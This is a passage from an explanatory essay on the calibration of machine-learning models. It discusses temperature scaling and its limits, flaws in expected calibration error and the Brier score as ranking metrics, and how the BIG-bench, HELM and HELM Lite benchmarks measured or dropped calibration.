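| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model's predictions separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't very well, but its Brier score was worse than on trivia. Its predictions on unfamiliar tasks were often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low. They did change sensibly with new information. For a question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, adding the relevant Wikipedia article to the prompt raised the predicted chance of success from 18% to 78%.

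In what they call "a quick experiment", Kadavath and colleagues tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers to train a model further. The models looked badly miscalibrated. This did not surprise the researchers, because RLHF tends to concentrate a model's probability on the responses that earn the most reward. Raising the temperature to a single value, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three different tests.

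This is good evidence that RLHF can distort the scale of a model's confidence while leaving most of the information in it intact. But the evidence covers only one developer's models and three tests. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature scaling cannot repair.

### When the data change after fitting

Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used to fit the temperature resemble those the model will later be used on. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when the two differ. The researchers trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, fitted temperatures on undistorted images, and then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity.

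Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but ECE rose significantly as the distortion increased. We would expect this because the temperature stays fixed. Suppose a temperature makes confidence match an accuracy of 80% on clear photographs. If blurring then cuts accuracy to 50% but corrected confidence only to 65%, the model is overconfident by 15 points.

Two other methods tended to hold up better. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout averages repeated predictions from one network with random parts switched off. Ensembles did best under heavy distortion. Training and running several networks takes more computation than fitting one number, although five networks gave most of the benefit. In a smaller test on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, every other method except the uncorrected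 network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling.

A defender of the argument can point out that temperature scaling still did much better than no correction on the distorted photographs. A calibration column computed on the standard test images would also not have shown the problem, because temperature scaling does well on those. The study by Ovadia and colleagues is therefore a stronger reason to test calibration on altered data than to add an ECE figure to an existing leaderboard.

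A developer can also refit the temperature on labelled examples from the new conditions, but these often aren't available, at least at first. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner has no confirmed diagnoses from it on the first day.

### One temperature for many tasks

A general-purpose model can be more overconfident on some kinds of question than on others. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of yes-or-no questions in history and law, always with 95% confidence. It is right 90% of the time in history and 70% in law. The best single temperature is about 2.1, which lowers its confidence to 80% on every question. ECE over all the questions is then zero, even though the model is 10 points underconfident in history and 10 points overconfident in law.

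Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 worked on three tests, which suggests that such differences may sometimes be small. Later work found them large enough to matter. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that RLHF changes calibration by varying amounts. Its method predicts a separate temperature for each token, and the paper reports that this improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods on three language benchmarks. This repair can handle varied tasks, but it requires training an additional predictor instead of fitting one number.

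Even a well-chosen temperature may not make the output probabilities the best source of confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) asked chat models to state a probability in words or figures. For both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, these stated probabilities were better calibrated than the models' output probabilities, even when those were temperature-scaled.

### What a temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling does little to help a user tell which answers are likely to be wrong. It leaves the order of the confidences unchanged when there are two options, and when there are more it can change the order slightly but has no new information to improve it. The first section compared two perfectly calibrated models that were both 80% accurate. No temperature can turn the one that gave every answer 80% confidence into the one that gave 96% or 64%.

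If benchmarks should rank models on what is hard to fix, they should rank them on refinement error, the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. Accuracy is only a rough substitute because it depends only on which option the model ranks first. Berta and colleagues estimate refinement error by fitting a temperature and computing the remaining log loss. They report that selecting models this way gave a lower final loss across several kinds of model and data. A benchmark that followed their advice would need to collect probabilities, just as one that reported calibration would.

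Accuracy may still be a good enough substitute in practice. In the results of Guo and colleagues, ranking networks by log loss after temperature scaling gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy for all five networks on CIFAR-10, all five on CIFAR-100 and both on ImageNet. Before scaling, the two rankings differed on both CIFAR datasets. A developer who planned to correct the network's confidence could thus have used an accuracy leaderboard to choose the right network.

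However, these networks are few and similar, and most of them differ clearly in accuracy. The solar-flare forecasts described earlier had almost equal error rates but quite different discrimination. Top leaderboard models with nearly equal scores may be more like those forecasts than like LeNet and a ResNet.

### How repair methods compare in 2026

Temperature scaling no longer leads comparisons of repair methods. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, May 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on image classifiers and on models for tabular data, such as spreadsheets. Each experiment fitted every method to the same model's probabilities and measured how much it improved the Brier score. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards cannot reduce refinement error, so any improvement had to come from better calibration.

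They then computed each method's winrate, the share of competing methods that it beat. Structured matrix scaling came first on problems with more than two categories. It adjusts each category's score using the scores of all the others, with penalties that keep the adjustments small when data are scarce. Its winrate on image classifiers was close to 0.95, while leaving the model uncorrected scored below 0.2. Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling applied to raw scores, and beta calibration led on yes-or-no problems. Temperature scaling was not among the top five methods on problems with more than two categories, or among the top four on yes-or-no problems.

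These results weaken the claim that one number is enough. Structured matrix scaling fits K(K + 1) numbers for K categories, or 110 for ten. It can also change which category comes first, so a developer who chooses this leading method loses temperature scaling's guarantee that accuracy stays the same. But a winrate measures how often a method wins, not by how much, and temperature scaling may often lose narrowly. *CalArena* also judges the probabilities of all the categories, and says the methods could rank differently if only the top answer's probability were judged. It did not test language models.

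Repair was also less reliable on tabular data. On yes-or-no problems with older kinds of model, the best method in *CalArena* had a winrate of about 0.6, against about 0.5 for no correction. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested five other repairs on 21 kinds of classifier. Platt scaling, which adds a constant shift to the rescaling, improved log loss in only 49.8% of cases, compared with 67.1% for beta calibration. For some of the strongest models, such as CatBoost, repair usually made log loss worse. Part of the harm may come from setting aside labelled examples for the repair, which left fewer for training.

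Developers can usually correct an image classifier's calibration with temperature scaling, but they need to check the result on other data. Scaling can make a model that was already well calibrated less so.

### Confidence in the text that users read

Temperature scaling changes a model's probabilities, but most people who use a chatbot see only its sentences, which may sound certain or hesitant whatever the probability behind them. Developers can also raise the temperature while a model generates text, which makes less probable words more common. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that even at the maximum temperature, the language models it tested produced expressions of certainty more often than expressions of doubt.

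The same paper found that people relied on plainly worded answers 86% of the time, answers that expressed certainty 89% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt 10% of the time. People therefore trust a guess stated plainly nearly as much as one stated with certainty. Training may encourage models to state guesses plainly. A reward model, a system that scores answers during RLHF, gave plain answers an average score of 4.03 and hesitant ones −1.86.

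A defender could fairly reply that this is a separate fault that calls for a different measurement, but that reply narrows the argument considerably. The fact that developers can easily correct output probabilities is no reason not to benchmark the confidence that models express in words.

### Who can rely on the repair

The argument holds best for an organization that runs its own classifier on a steady stream of similar cases. For example, a factory might use software to sort photographs of parts and send a part to an inspector if the chance of a defect exceeds some threshold. The factory has the model's probabilities, and its inspectors supply new labels every week, so it can fit a temperature to its own parts and refit it whenever the camera changes. It doesn't need the model's raw scores, because *CalArena* found that fitting to the logarithms of the probabilities was never significantly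 worse than fitting to the raw scores.

The ECE of an uncorrected model could even mislead a developer who will fit their own correction. LeNet had by far the lowest ECE of the four CIFAR-100 networks in the table before temperature scaling, but two of the others had a lower ECE afterwards. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* treats temperature scaling as a way to remove a confounder that can hide differences between models. A leaderboard for such developers should report calibration or log loss after correction.

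The argument is much weaker for someone who asks a commercial chatbot about law one day and medicine the next. This person has no labelled examples, may not have access to probabilities, and depends on whatever correction the developer has made. The calibration of the released model is what matters to them, whether or not someone could have improved it.

Developers need to measure calibration to know whether a model needs temperature scaling, because accuracy doesn't reveal miscalibration. Temperature scaling also leaves accuracy unchanged, so applying it doesn't improve a model's rank on an accuracy leaderboard. Fitting a temperature takes less than a second, but it requires the same saved probabilities and labels as measuring calibration. A fitted temperature well above 1 indicates overconfidence. A benchmark could report this temperature with the calibration error before and after scaling,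 so readers could tell which models their developers had already corrected and which still needed correction.

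## The case against calibration error as a ranking score

A benchmark designer can accept that calibration matters and still object to the scores that measure it. Expected calibration error (ECE), the most common one, is easy to game and depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins. The Brier score avoids both problems, but differences in it mostly reflect differences in accuracy.

### A near-perfect score for useless confidence

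A developer can bring ECE close to zero, without retraining the model, by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It gives half its answers 98% confidence, and 94% of those are right. It gives the other half 70% confidence, and 66% of those are right. Its confidence is 4 points too high in both halves, so its ECE is 0.04. The developer knows from earlier tests that the model is right about 79% of the time, and replaces every confidence with 79%. ECE falls to 0.01, and accuracy stays at 80%.

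The model's user is worse off. Suppose again that a check costs $1 and an unnoticed mistake costs $10. With the original confidences, the user checks only the 500 doubtful answers and misses 30 mistakes among the others, at a total cost of $800. With a confidence of 79% on every answer, the user checks all 1,000 and spends $1,000.

Chidambaram and Ge tried this replacement on the Vision Transformer they had also corrected with temperature scaling. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and used that figure as its confidence on 40,000 others. All three versions in the table are 85.14% accurate.

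| Version | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Same confidence for every photograph | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant confidence has by far the best ECE and the worst log loss and Brier score. Its log loss is high partly because Chidambaram and Ge divided the remaining 15% evenly among the other 999 categories, so each wrong answer has a loss of about 8.8 nats. The trick would also show up in its AUROC, which would be 0.5.

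For the same reason, Ferrer and colleagues warn against using ECE to judge whether a system's probabilities are reliable. They recommend dividing the system's log loss by the log loss of a baseline that ignores its input and always reports how common each category is. NIST's measure for speech recognition is based on a similar comparison.

ECE can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 openly available models, mainly on science questions. They found that training a model to follow instructions often makes it put nearly all its probability on one option. When almost every confidence is close to 100%, ECE is close to the error rate, so it mostly measures accuracy.

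Müller and colleagues illustrate this with two reliability diagrams. In one, answers with higher confidence were clearly more often right. In the other, confidence was not meaningfully related to correctness, but the ECE was better (lower). The AUROC was only slightly worse, so it would have done little to reveal the problem either. They advise using ECE only alongside such diagrams and other metrics.

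### How the choice of bins can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models each answer 20 questions. Model A gives ten answers 95% confidence and ten 65%. Model B gives ten answers 88% and ten 82%. Each model gets eight right in each group of ten, so both are 80% accurate.

| Bins | ECE of model A | ECE of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Two of equal width (0–50% and 50–100%) | 0 | 0.05 |
| Two holding ten answers each | 0.15 | 0.05 |
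| Ten of equal width | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Model A wins with two bins of equal width, because all its answers fall in the upper bin and its overconfidence at 95% cancels its underconfidence at 65%. Moving the boundary or adding bins separates the 95% answers from the 65% answers, and model B wins. Model B also wins on the Brier score, which needs no bins, with 0.16 against model A's 0.18, where lower is better.

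Using more bins reveals errors that would otherwise cancel, but it also leaves fewer answers in each bin, which biases ECE upwards. ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive, so gaps that arise by chance add up. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers, all with confidence very close to 80%. If the evaluator puts them in one bin, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.02. With ten bins of 20 answers, the average is about 0.07. Some benchmarks are this small, such as GPQA Diamond, which has 198 expert-level science questions.

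Chidambaram and Ge list several proposed remedies, including bins with equal numbers of answers, corrections for the bias, and smooth curves in place of bins. A leaderboard host could choose one method in advance and apply it to every entry. This would stop authors from choosing bins that make their own model look better, though a different method might still produce a different winner.

### What published calibration results leave out

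Chidambaram and Ge also examined how influential papers report calibration. Their main objection is that many papers report only accuracy and ECE, or a close variant of ECE, and a constant confidence looks excellent on both. They do not claim that the published figures are wrong.

Chidambaram and Ge's examples include a 2019 paper on Mixup (a method that blends training examples), two papers on combining several networks, and two early studies of language models. Even Guo and colleagues put log loss in an appendix. Chidambaram and Ge chose these papers, each with at least 100 citations, as illustrations, so their review does not show how common the practice is. They add that later work has repeatedly confirmed many of the findings.

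A Brier score that covers only the model's chosen answer, as in *Just Ask for Calibration*, can also be almost perfect for a model that is always wrong. Suppose a model must choose among 1,000 categories and always picks a wrong one, with confidence just above 0.1%. Its score on the chosen answers is about 0.000001, while its Brier score over all the categories is about 1, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. This objection is weaker against a leaderboard that also shows accuracy, because an accuracy of 0% would make the problem obvious.

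Chidambaram and Ge also criticize papers that do not show how often a model reports each level of confidence. Good calibration at 20% confidence matters little if the model almost never reports 20%.

They propose that authors first choose an overall score, such as log loss or the Brier score. Authors would then report that score, the part of it due to miscalibration, and accuracy. A new kind of reliability diagram would accompany the figures, with three elements:

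- a curve of accuracy against confidence
- a band around the curve, which is wider where more of the loss comes from something other than miscalibrated confidence
- a second curve showing how often the model uses each confidence

For the Vision Transformer with a constant confidence, the diagram has a very wide band at a single point. The diagram uses smoothing instead of bins, but the evaluator still has to choose how much to smooth.

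A paper has room for a diagram and several figures, but a leaderboard that sorts by one column needs a single number. The overall log loss or Brier score is the obvious candidate, because the trick of giving every prediction the same confidence makes it worse.

### How closely the Brier score follows accuracy

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue against using the Brier score to compare models. They studied whether benchmarks presented as AI safety measures capture anything beyond general ability. They correlated results on most language benchmarks with a capability score derived from 12 tests, but for calibration they used accuracy on the same dataset. The table gives the correlations. A positive figure means that more accurate models tended to score better.

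| Models and dataset | Accuracy and Brier score | Accuracy and RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, MMLU | 95.5% | 20.1% |
| Image classifiers, ImageNet | 98.5% | 15.2% |

The Brier score includes refinement error, which usually falls as accuracy rises. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer the same confidence has a Brier score of 0.24 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time. Ren and colleagues worry that a developer could present such an improvement as progress on safety when the model has only become more accurate. They recommend RMS calibration error, which leaves out refinement error.

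That recommendation brings back the first problem, because giving every answer the same confidence can also reduce RMS calibration error to almost zero. A designer who wants a single number must therefore choose between a score that is easy to game and one that mostly tracks accuracy.

The correlation of 95.5% overstates how redundant the Brier score would be on a leaderboard. The chat models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred times that, so they differed greatly in accuracy. The leading models on a benchmark may be much closer in accuracy. The three models compared in the first section were all 80% accurate, yet their Brier scores ranged from 0.134 to 0.196.

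### Comparing calibration at equal accuracy

ECE can also favour the more accurate model. Suppose two models give every answer 95% confidence, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%. Their ECEs are 0.35 and 0.15, although they express confidence in exactly the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that such comparisons are unfair and propose a method called ACE, for accuracy-controlled evaluation. It compares two models in three ways:

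- *Shared outcomes:* the evaluator keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- *Reweighting:* the evaluator gives the stronger model's wrong answers more weight and its right answers less, until its weighted accuracy equals the weaker model's.
- *Shared answers:* each model rates its confidence in both models' answers.

Yang and colleagues tested eight pairs of openly available models on five datasets. Each pair was either a small and a large model from one family or the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The table shows ECE for two sizes of Qwen2.5 on trivia questions, calculated from the confidence the models stated.

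| | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 71.7% |
| Ordinary ECE | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Shared outcomes | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Reweighting | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Shared answers | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The large model is better calibrated by ordinary ECE and on shared answers, but the small model is clearly better calibrated after reweighting. The two are almost equal on shared outcomes.

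The calibration ranking of the two models reversed in 265 of 720 comparisons (37%) across all pairs, datasets, scores and types of confidence. When the researchers resampled the questions 2,000 times, 122 of these reversals, about one in six of all comparisons, persisted in at least 95% of the samples and so are unlikely to be due to chance.

Reversals were much less common when the models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points, so comparing closely matched models at the top of a leaderboard should be less affected than comparing a small model with a large one.

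A reversal after reweighting does not prove that the original ranking was wrong. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and always reports 80%, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the first model's results to an accuracy of 60% leaves its confidence at 80%, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.20 and it appears worse than the second. But users rely on the model at its actual accuracy, and ordinary ECE measures the gap between that accuracy and the model's confidence. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting ACE results alongside the ordinary scores and reading ACE's three comparisons together.

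### How much these defects explain

Benchmark designers used accuracy even though it also has defects. Blagec and colleagues noted that it can mislead when one category is much more common than the others. It is also imprecise on small tests. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error on 198 questions is nearly 3 percentage points.

Most of the objections apply to ranking models by calibration alone. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because its expected accuracy is 25%, but an accuracy column would show that it does no better than chance. Accuracy would not expose the developer who replaced every confidence with 79%, so a leaderboard would also need a third column, such as the Brier score or AUROC. The student contest at the Technical University of Denmark combined ranks on four metrics, so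 an entry with a constant confidence could do well on ECE but would finish at or near the bottom on AUROC.

The dates also make these defects a poor explanation for how the neglect began. The ImageNet contest started in 2010 and GLUE appeared in 2018. The work on binning that Chidambaram and Ge cite dates mainly from 2019 to 2022, and their own paper and *Safetywashing* came out in 2024. Designers could have known earlier that a constant forecast can be calibrated, which Chidambaram and Ge call well known, but the creators of ImageNet and GLUE did not give this as a reason for their choice of metrics. Even in 2024, Ren and colleagues wrote that most arguments against working on calibration were that it is too easy or not important enough.

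Flaws in ECE also cannot explain why leaderboards left out the Brier score, which is older than any of these benchmarks and needs no bins. A more plausible reason is that the Brier score overlaps with accuracy. The ImageNet organizers did drop measures that never changed the ranking, but they could not tell whether the Brier score would have changed it, because submissions contained only labels without probabilities.

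The defects may have discouraged later hosts, who had to choose among several disputed scores, but Liang and colleagues still included ECE in their 2022 evaluation suite.

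## Calibration in BIG-bench and HELM

In 2022, five years after Guo and colleagues published their study, two large evaluation suites measured calibration: BIG-bench, released in June, and HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), released in November. An evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks that researchers run on many models under one protocol. The BIG-bench and HELM organizers ran the models themselves, so they could compare calibration across models without relying on figures from earlier papers. Both suites soon had smaller successors that left calibration out.

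### The five-year delay

Calibration was an established topic in machine learning well before 2022, but less so in language research. When Liang and colleagues planned HELM at Stanford University, they listed the qualities a language model should have. Some of these, including calibration, were not standard topics at language conferences, so they also went through the calls for papers of other AI conferences. Calibration or uncertainty was listed as a topic for the main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and for AAAI, a general AI conference, but not for the four language conferences they checked.

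This is rough evidence, because a conference can accept papers on subjects that its call doesn't mention. The topic is also missing from the entry for a group of conferences that includes Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, where one would expect it. Still, a divide between the two fields would help explain why people building language benchmarks were slow to respond to a study done mostly on photographs.

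Another obstacle was that researchers tested different models on different datasets. Before HELM, they had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tests. The original papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common. Running HELM's 30 models on the same questions took 17 million queries, which cost $38,001 for the commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones.

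Few authors would spend so much on running models just to compare their calibration, but benchmark organizers who are already running the models can do so at almost no extra cost.

### What BIG-bench measured and its successors kept

BIG-bench contains 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The tasks include logic puzzles, questions on physics and biology, and tests of social bias. In the 2022 paper that introduced the suite, Srivastava and colleagues tested OpenAI and Google models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. On multiple-choice tasks, they computed ECE and the Brier score as well as accuracy. Calibration improved with model size but remained poor.

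The BIG-bench team found that larger language models were better calibrated, whereas Minderer and colleagues found that larger networks were somewhat worse calibrated within most families of image classifiers. The ECE results are better evidence for the BIG-bench finding than the Brier scores, which tend to improve whenever accuracy does. Kadavath and colleagues also found that larger models were better calibrated on BIG-bench's multiple-choice tasks. But both language-model studies worked mainly with models trained only to predict text, so their results are weak evidence about chatbots, which are trained further.

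Running 204 tasks on a large model takes a lot of compute, so the organizers also defined BIG-bench Lite, a set of 24 tasks. Its leaderboard averages the tasks' main scores, which are usually a form of accuracy.

Suzgun and colleagues made another selection, BIG-bench Hard (BBH), from tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists their other grounds for excluding a task:

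- it had more than three subtasks
- it had fewer than 103 examples
- it had no scores from human raters
- its metric was neither multiple choice nor exact match

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if its text is identical to the reference answer, so it needs no probabilities. An evaluator could still have measured calibration on the multiple-choice questions among the 23 remaining tasks. But Suzgun and colleagues were testing whether models did better when they wrote out their reasoning first, and for that they only needed to grade the final answers.

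Later users often chose simple scoring too. *State of What Art?* (2024) used 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite and 15 from BBH to study how much a prompt's wording affects results. Its researchers chose only classification and multiple-choice tasks from BBH. These would have suited a calibration measurement, but the researchers scored them by exact match, which they considered somewhat strict but "fair and straightforward".

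*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) calls BIG-bench and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) de facto standards for measuring general reasoning, and says researchers have favoured BBH in recent years. The paper presents a harder replacement, partly because models can solve some BBH problems by shortcuts. For example, in a task where models name shapes from drawing commands, three line commands always mean a triangle.

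*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes all 6,511 BBH questions in a comparison of methods for estimating confidence. The questions themselves therefore don't prevent researchers from reporting calibration when they compare models.

### How HELM measured confidence

Liang and colleagues designed HELM so that other qualities would not be "second-class citizens to accuracy". They measured accuracy and six others: calibration, robustness to changes such as typos, fairness across dialects and social groups, bias, toxicity, and efficiency. Earlier benchmarks had often tested such qualities on separate datasets. HELM measured all seven on the same 16 core tests wherever possible, and covered 98 of the 112 combinations of test and quality.

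"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models", the HELM paper, selects qualities that an outsider can measure without knowing how a developer built the model. It treats a language model as a black box that takes a prompt and returns text with its log probabilities. Calibration qualified only because the paper assumes that developers will provide those probabilities.

Liang and colleagues measured each model's confidence from its output probabilities. For an exam-style question, the prompt usually contains five solved examples, then the new question with its lettered options. The model writes a single token, such as "D", and its confidence is the probability of that token. Liang and colleagues also used a format in which the model sees one option at a time and the evaluator compares the options' probabilities.

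HELM computed ECE with ten bins, each holding the same number of answers. A test had at most 1,000 questions, so each bin held at most 100 answers. At that size, a perfectly calibrated model that was always about 80% confident would have an average ECE of about 0.03 by chance. HELM's results can therefore show only large differences in calibration.

HELM also has two measures of selective accuracy, which show how well a model would do if it could abstain on its least confident answers. One is the accuracy of the most confident 10% of answers. The other averages accuracy over every possible cut-off:

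average selective accuracy = (1/n) Σᵣ aᵣ

where n is the number of answers and aᵣ is the accuracy of the r most confident ones.

Suppose a model gets three of five questions right, and its right answers rank first, second and fourth by confidence. Its accuracies on its one, two, three, four and five most confident answers are 1, 1, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.6, which average 0.80. If the right answers rank second, fourth and fifth instead, the average is 0.39, though accuracy on all five questions is still 60%.

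Like AUROC, these measures use only the order of the confidences, but they also rise with accuracy. Liang and colleagues included them alongside ECE because many models assign lower confidence to the questions they are more likely to get wrong, even when their probabilities are miscalibrated.

### Tests and models without calibration scores

HELM reports calibration for 14 of the 16 core tests. In the other two, models summarize news articles, and summaries are difficult to mark as simply right or wrong.

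Five models, including T5 and the Chinese model GLM, also lacked usable probabilities, so Liang and colleagues could not run them on tests that require probabilities as well as text. One such test was HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible ending for a passage. Liang and colleagues suggest that these models may be fundamentally unable to supply the probabilities.

AI21 Labs' interface returned incorrect probabilities for its J1 models when the temperature was set to zero. Liang and colleagues say they therefore left out these models' calibration results, but elsewhere in the paper they write that all three had an ECE of roughly 0.5 or more on several question-answering tests. Those figures may reflect the faulty interface rather than the models, so they are not good evidence of poor calibration.

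### What HELM found about accuracy and calibration

The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied from test to test, even between two tests of common sense. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, which asks about elementary science, with a correlation above 0.8, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where accuracy and calibration error had a correlation above 0.85.

The table lists some of the larger calibration errors. IMDB asks whether film reviews are positive or negative, and RAFT is a set of varied classification tasks.

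| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Minimum due to underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | OpenAI's text-davinci-002 | 81.5% | 0.286 | 0.10 |
| HellaSwag | Cohere's largest model | 81.1% | 0.341 | 0.15 |
| IMDB | GLM | 95.5% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| IMDB | BLOOM | about 95% | 0.353 | 0.30 |
| IMDB | YaLM | 83.6% | 0.418 | 0.25 |
| RAFT | GPT-J | at least 78% | 0.457 | 0.24 |

Overconfidence can contribute no more to ECE than the error rate, and the last column shows how far ECE exceeds that limit. BLOOM was wrong on about 5% of film reviews, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.05 of its ECE of 0.353. At least 0.30 must come from underconfidence, assuming that Liang and colleagues counted the same answers as right for the error rate and ECE.

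All six results therefore include substantial underconfidence, which readers might not expect from a high ECE. This could explain the pattern on HellaSwag, because if every model's confidence stays low, the more accurate models have a larger gap between confidence and accuracy.

The way HELM records confidence may contribute to this. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 60% and "negative" 3%, and divides the rest among tokens that are not valid labels. The probability of its answer is only 60%, even though it rates "positive" 20 times as likely as "negative". Dividing by the combined probability of the two labels would raise its confidence to 95%.

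Other tests gave different results. Cohere's largest model had an ECE of only 0.06 on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories. On CivilComments, where models judge whether online comments are toxic, every model had an ECE of at least 0.40. Most models were also barely more accurate than guessing there, and the more accurate ones tended to be better calibrated.

The format of a question also affected both accuracy and calibration. OPT, a large model from Meta, got 79.1% of HellaSwag questions right when each ending was presented separately, but only 30.2% when all of them were presented together as lettered options. For all six models tested, the format with the highest accuracy also had the lowest calibration error, even though the more accurate models were worse calibrated on the same test. Anyone comparing ECE figures from two papers would need to check that both used the same format.

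BIG-bench's finding about model size is compatible with these results. The models in HELM came from 12 organizations and differed in training as well as size, so HELM's correlations do not isolate the effect of size.

### How much others used the results

*Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022), the November 2022 announcement of HELM, highlights five of the HELM paper's 25 main findings. Calibration appears in only one of them, as an example of how changing the prompt can alter a trend. But bias, toxicity and efficiency, three of HELM's other metrics, appear in none of the five, so calibration was not unusually neglected. The full paper lists calibration third among its findings and discusses it for several tasks.

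Developers seem to have used the results even less. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the developers' reports they reviewed, so none of those reports quoted one from HELM or BIG-bench. Their review and the announcement are a small sample. They support the claim that model comparisons made little use of these results but cannot show how often researchers consulted HELM's calibration tables without citing them.

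HELM's design may have limited its influence on rankings. It produced a table of tests and metrics for each model instead of a single score. Liang and colleagues argued that no single way of combining the results would suit every user, and they expected users to weight the metrics differently. They also acknowledged that so many results could overwhelm readers, and that single numbers are useful for making decisions. They left combining the metrics to future work.

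### Why HELM Lite dropped calibration

About a year later, the Stanford group released a smaller benchmark with a single ranking. Liang, Mai and colleagues, in *HELM Lite*, describe the original suite, which they now call HELM Classic, as comprehensive but "quite heavyweight". HELM Lite, released in December 2023, covers only capabilities. It adds tests of law, medicine and translation, and leaves out several of the original measurements:

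| Dropped from HELM Classic | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Many newer models did not expose probabilities |
| Perplexity | Newer models often did not expose probabilities, and long documents caused technical difficulties |
| Robustness and fairness | The simple measures used were well correlated with accuracy |
| Search | It was very expensive to run |

Robustness and fairness were dropped because they nearly always ranked models as accuracy did, so leaving them out lost little information. That reason would not have justified dropping calibration. As accuracy rose, calibration improved on OpenBookQA but worsened on HellaSwag, so accuracy was a poor substitute for it. Measuring robustness and fairness also required running the models on altered versions of the questions, whereas measuring calibration used the same answers as accuracy.

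The lost search test had also depended on the models' confidence. Liang and colleagues asked the models whether each passage answered a search query, then ranked the passages using the probabilities the models assigned to "yes" and "no". A model therefore needed useful probabilities to score well, even though the official metric measured only ranking quality.

Missing probabilities were an obstacle for some models, but not all. Ten of the 31 models listed for HELM Lite came from the open families Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Yi, so evaluators could run them and compute the probabilities. Five of HELM Lite's ten tests, including MMLU and OpenBookQA, had calibration scores in HELM Classic. The organizers could have kept a calibration column for the open models and left the other entries blank. They could also have measured confidence differently, such as by prompting each model for a confidence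 estimate. But a partly empty column would have been less useful for comparing the leading commercial models and would have complicated a benchmark meant to be simple.

HELM Lite ranks models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a test's main accuracy metric, averaged across tests. Because win rates avoid averaging scores with different units, the calculation could also have included a calibration score. HELM Classic had already compared models head to head on calibration error.

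HELM Capabilities, the general leaderboard Stanford released in 2025, did not restore calibration. It averages scores from five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, and none of those scores uses a model's confidence.

### Leaderboards that had the probabilities

Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, ranked models on its Open LLM Leaderboard by an average of benchmark scores that did not include calibration. Missing probabilities cannot explain the omission, because the leaderboard covered models with published weights and Hugging Face could compute a probability for every answer option. It retired the leaderboard in 2025.

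BBH was one of six benchmarks in the second version of Hugging Face's leaderboard. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* lists the BBH tasks and how many answer options each has. One task, for example, consists of 250 true-or-false questions on Boolean logic. Hugging Face scored BBH questions much as MMLU's creators had scored theirs, by taking the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer and discarding the probability.

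Hugging Face used the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program from the research group EleutherAI that many developers also use. The harness usually reports accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but it also supports the Brier score and can save the likelihood of each option for every question. ECE can be computed from these likelihoods, so a leaderboard host who saves them for open models can add calibration later without running the models again.

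## Measuring confidence when models do not reveal probabilities

A leaderboard host cannot save answer likelihoods for several of the leading commercial models because their developers do not return them. HELM Lite's organizers left out calibration in 2023 because of missing probabilities. Probabilities have since become even less available, mainly because developers now sell models that reason at length before they answer.

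### Which models return probabilities in 2026

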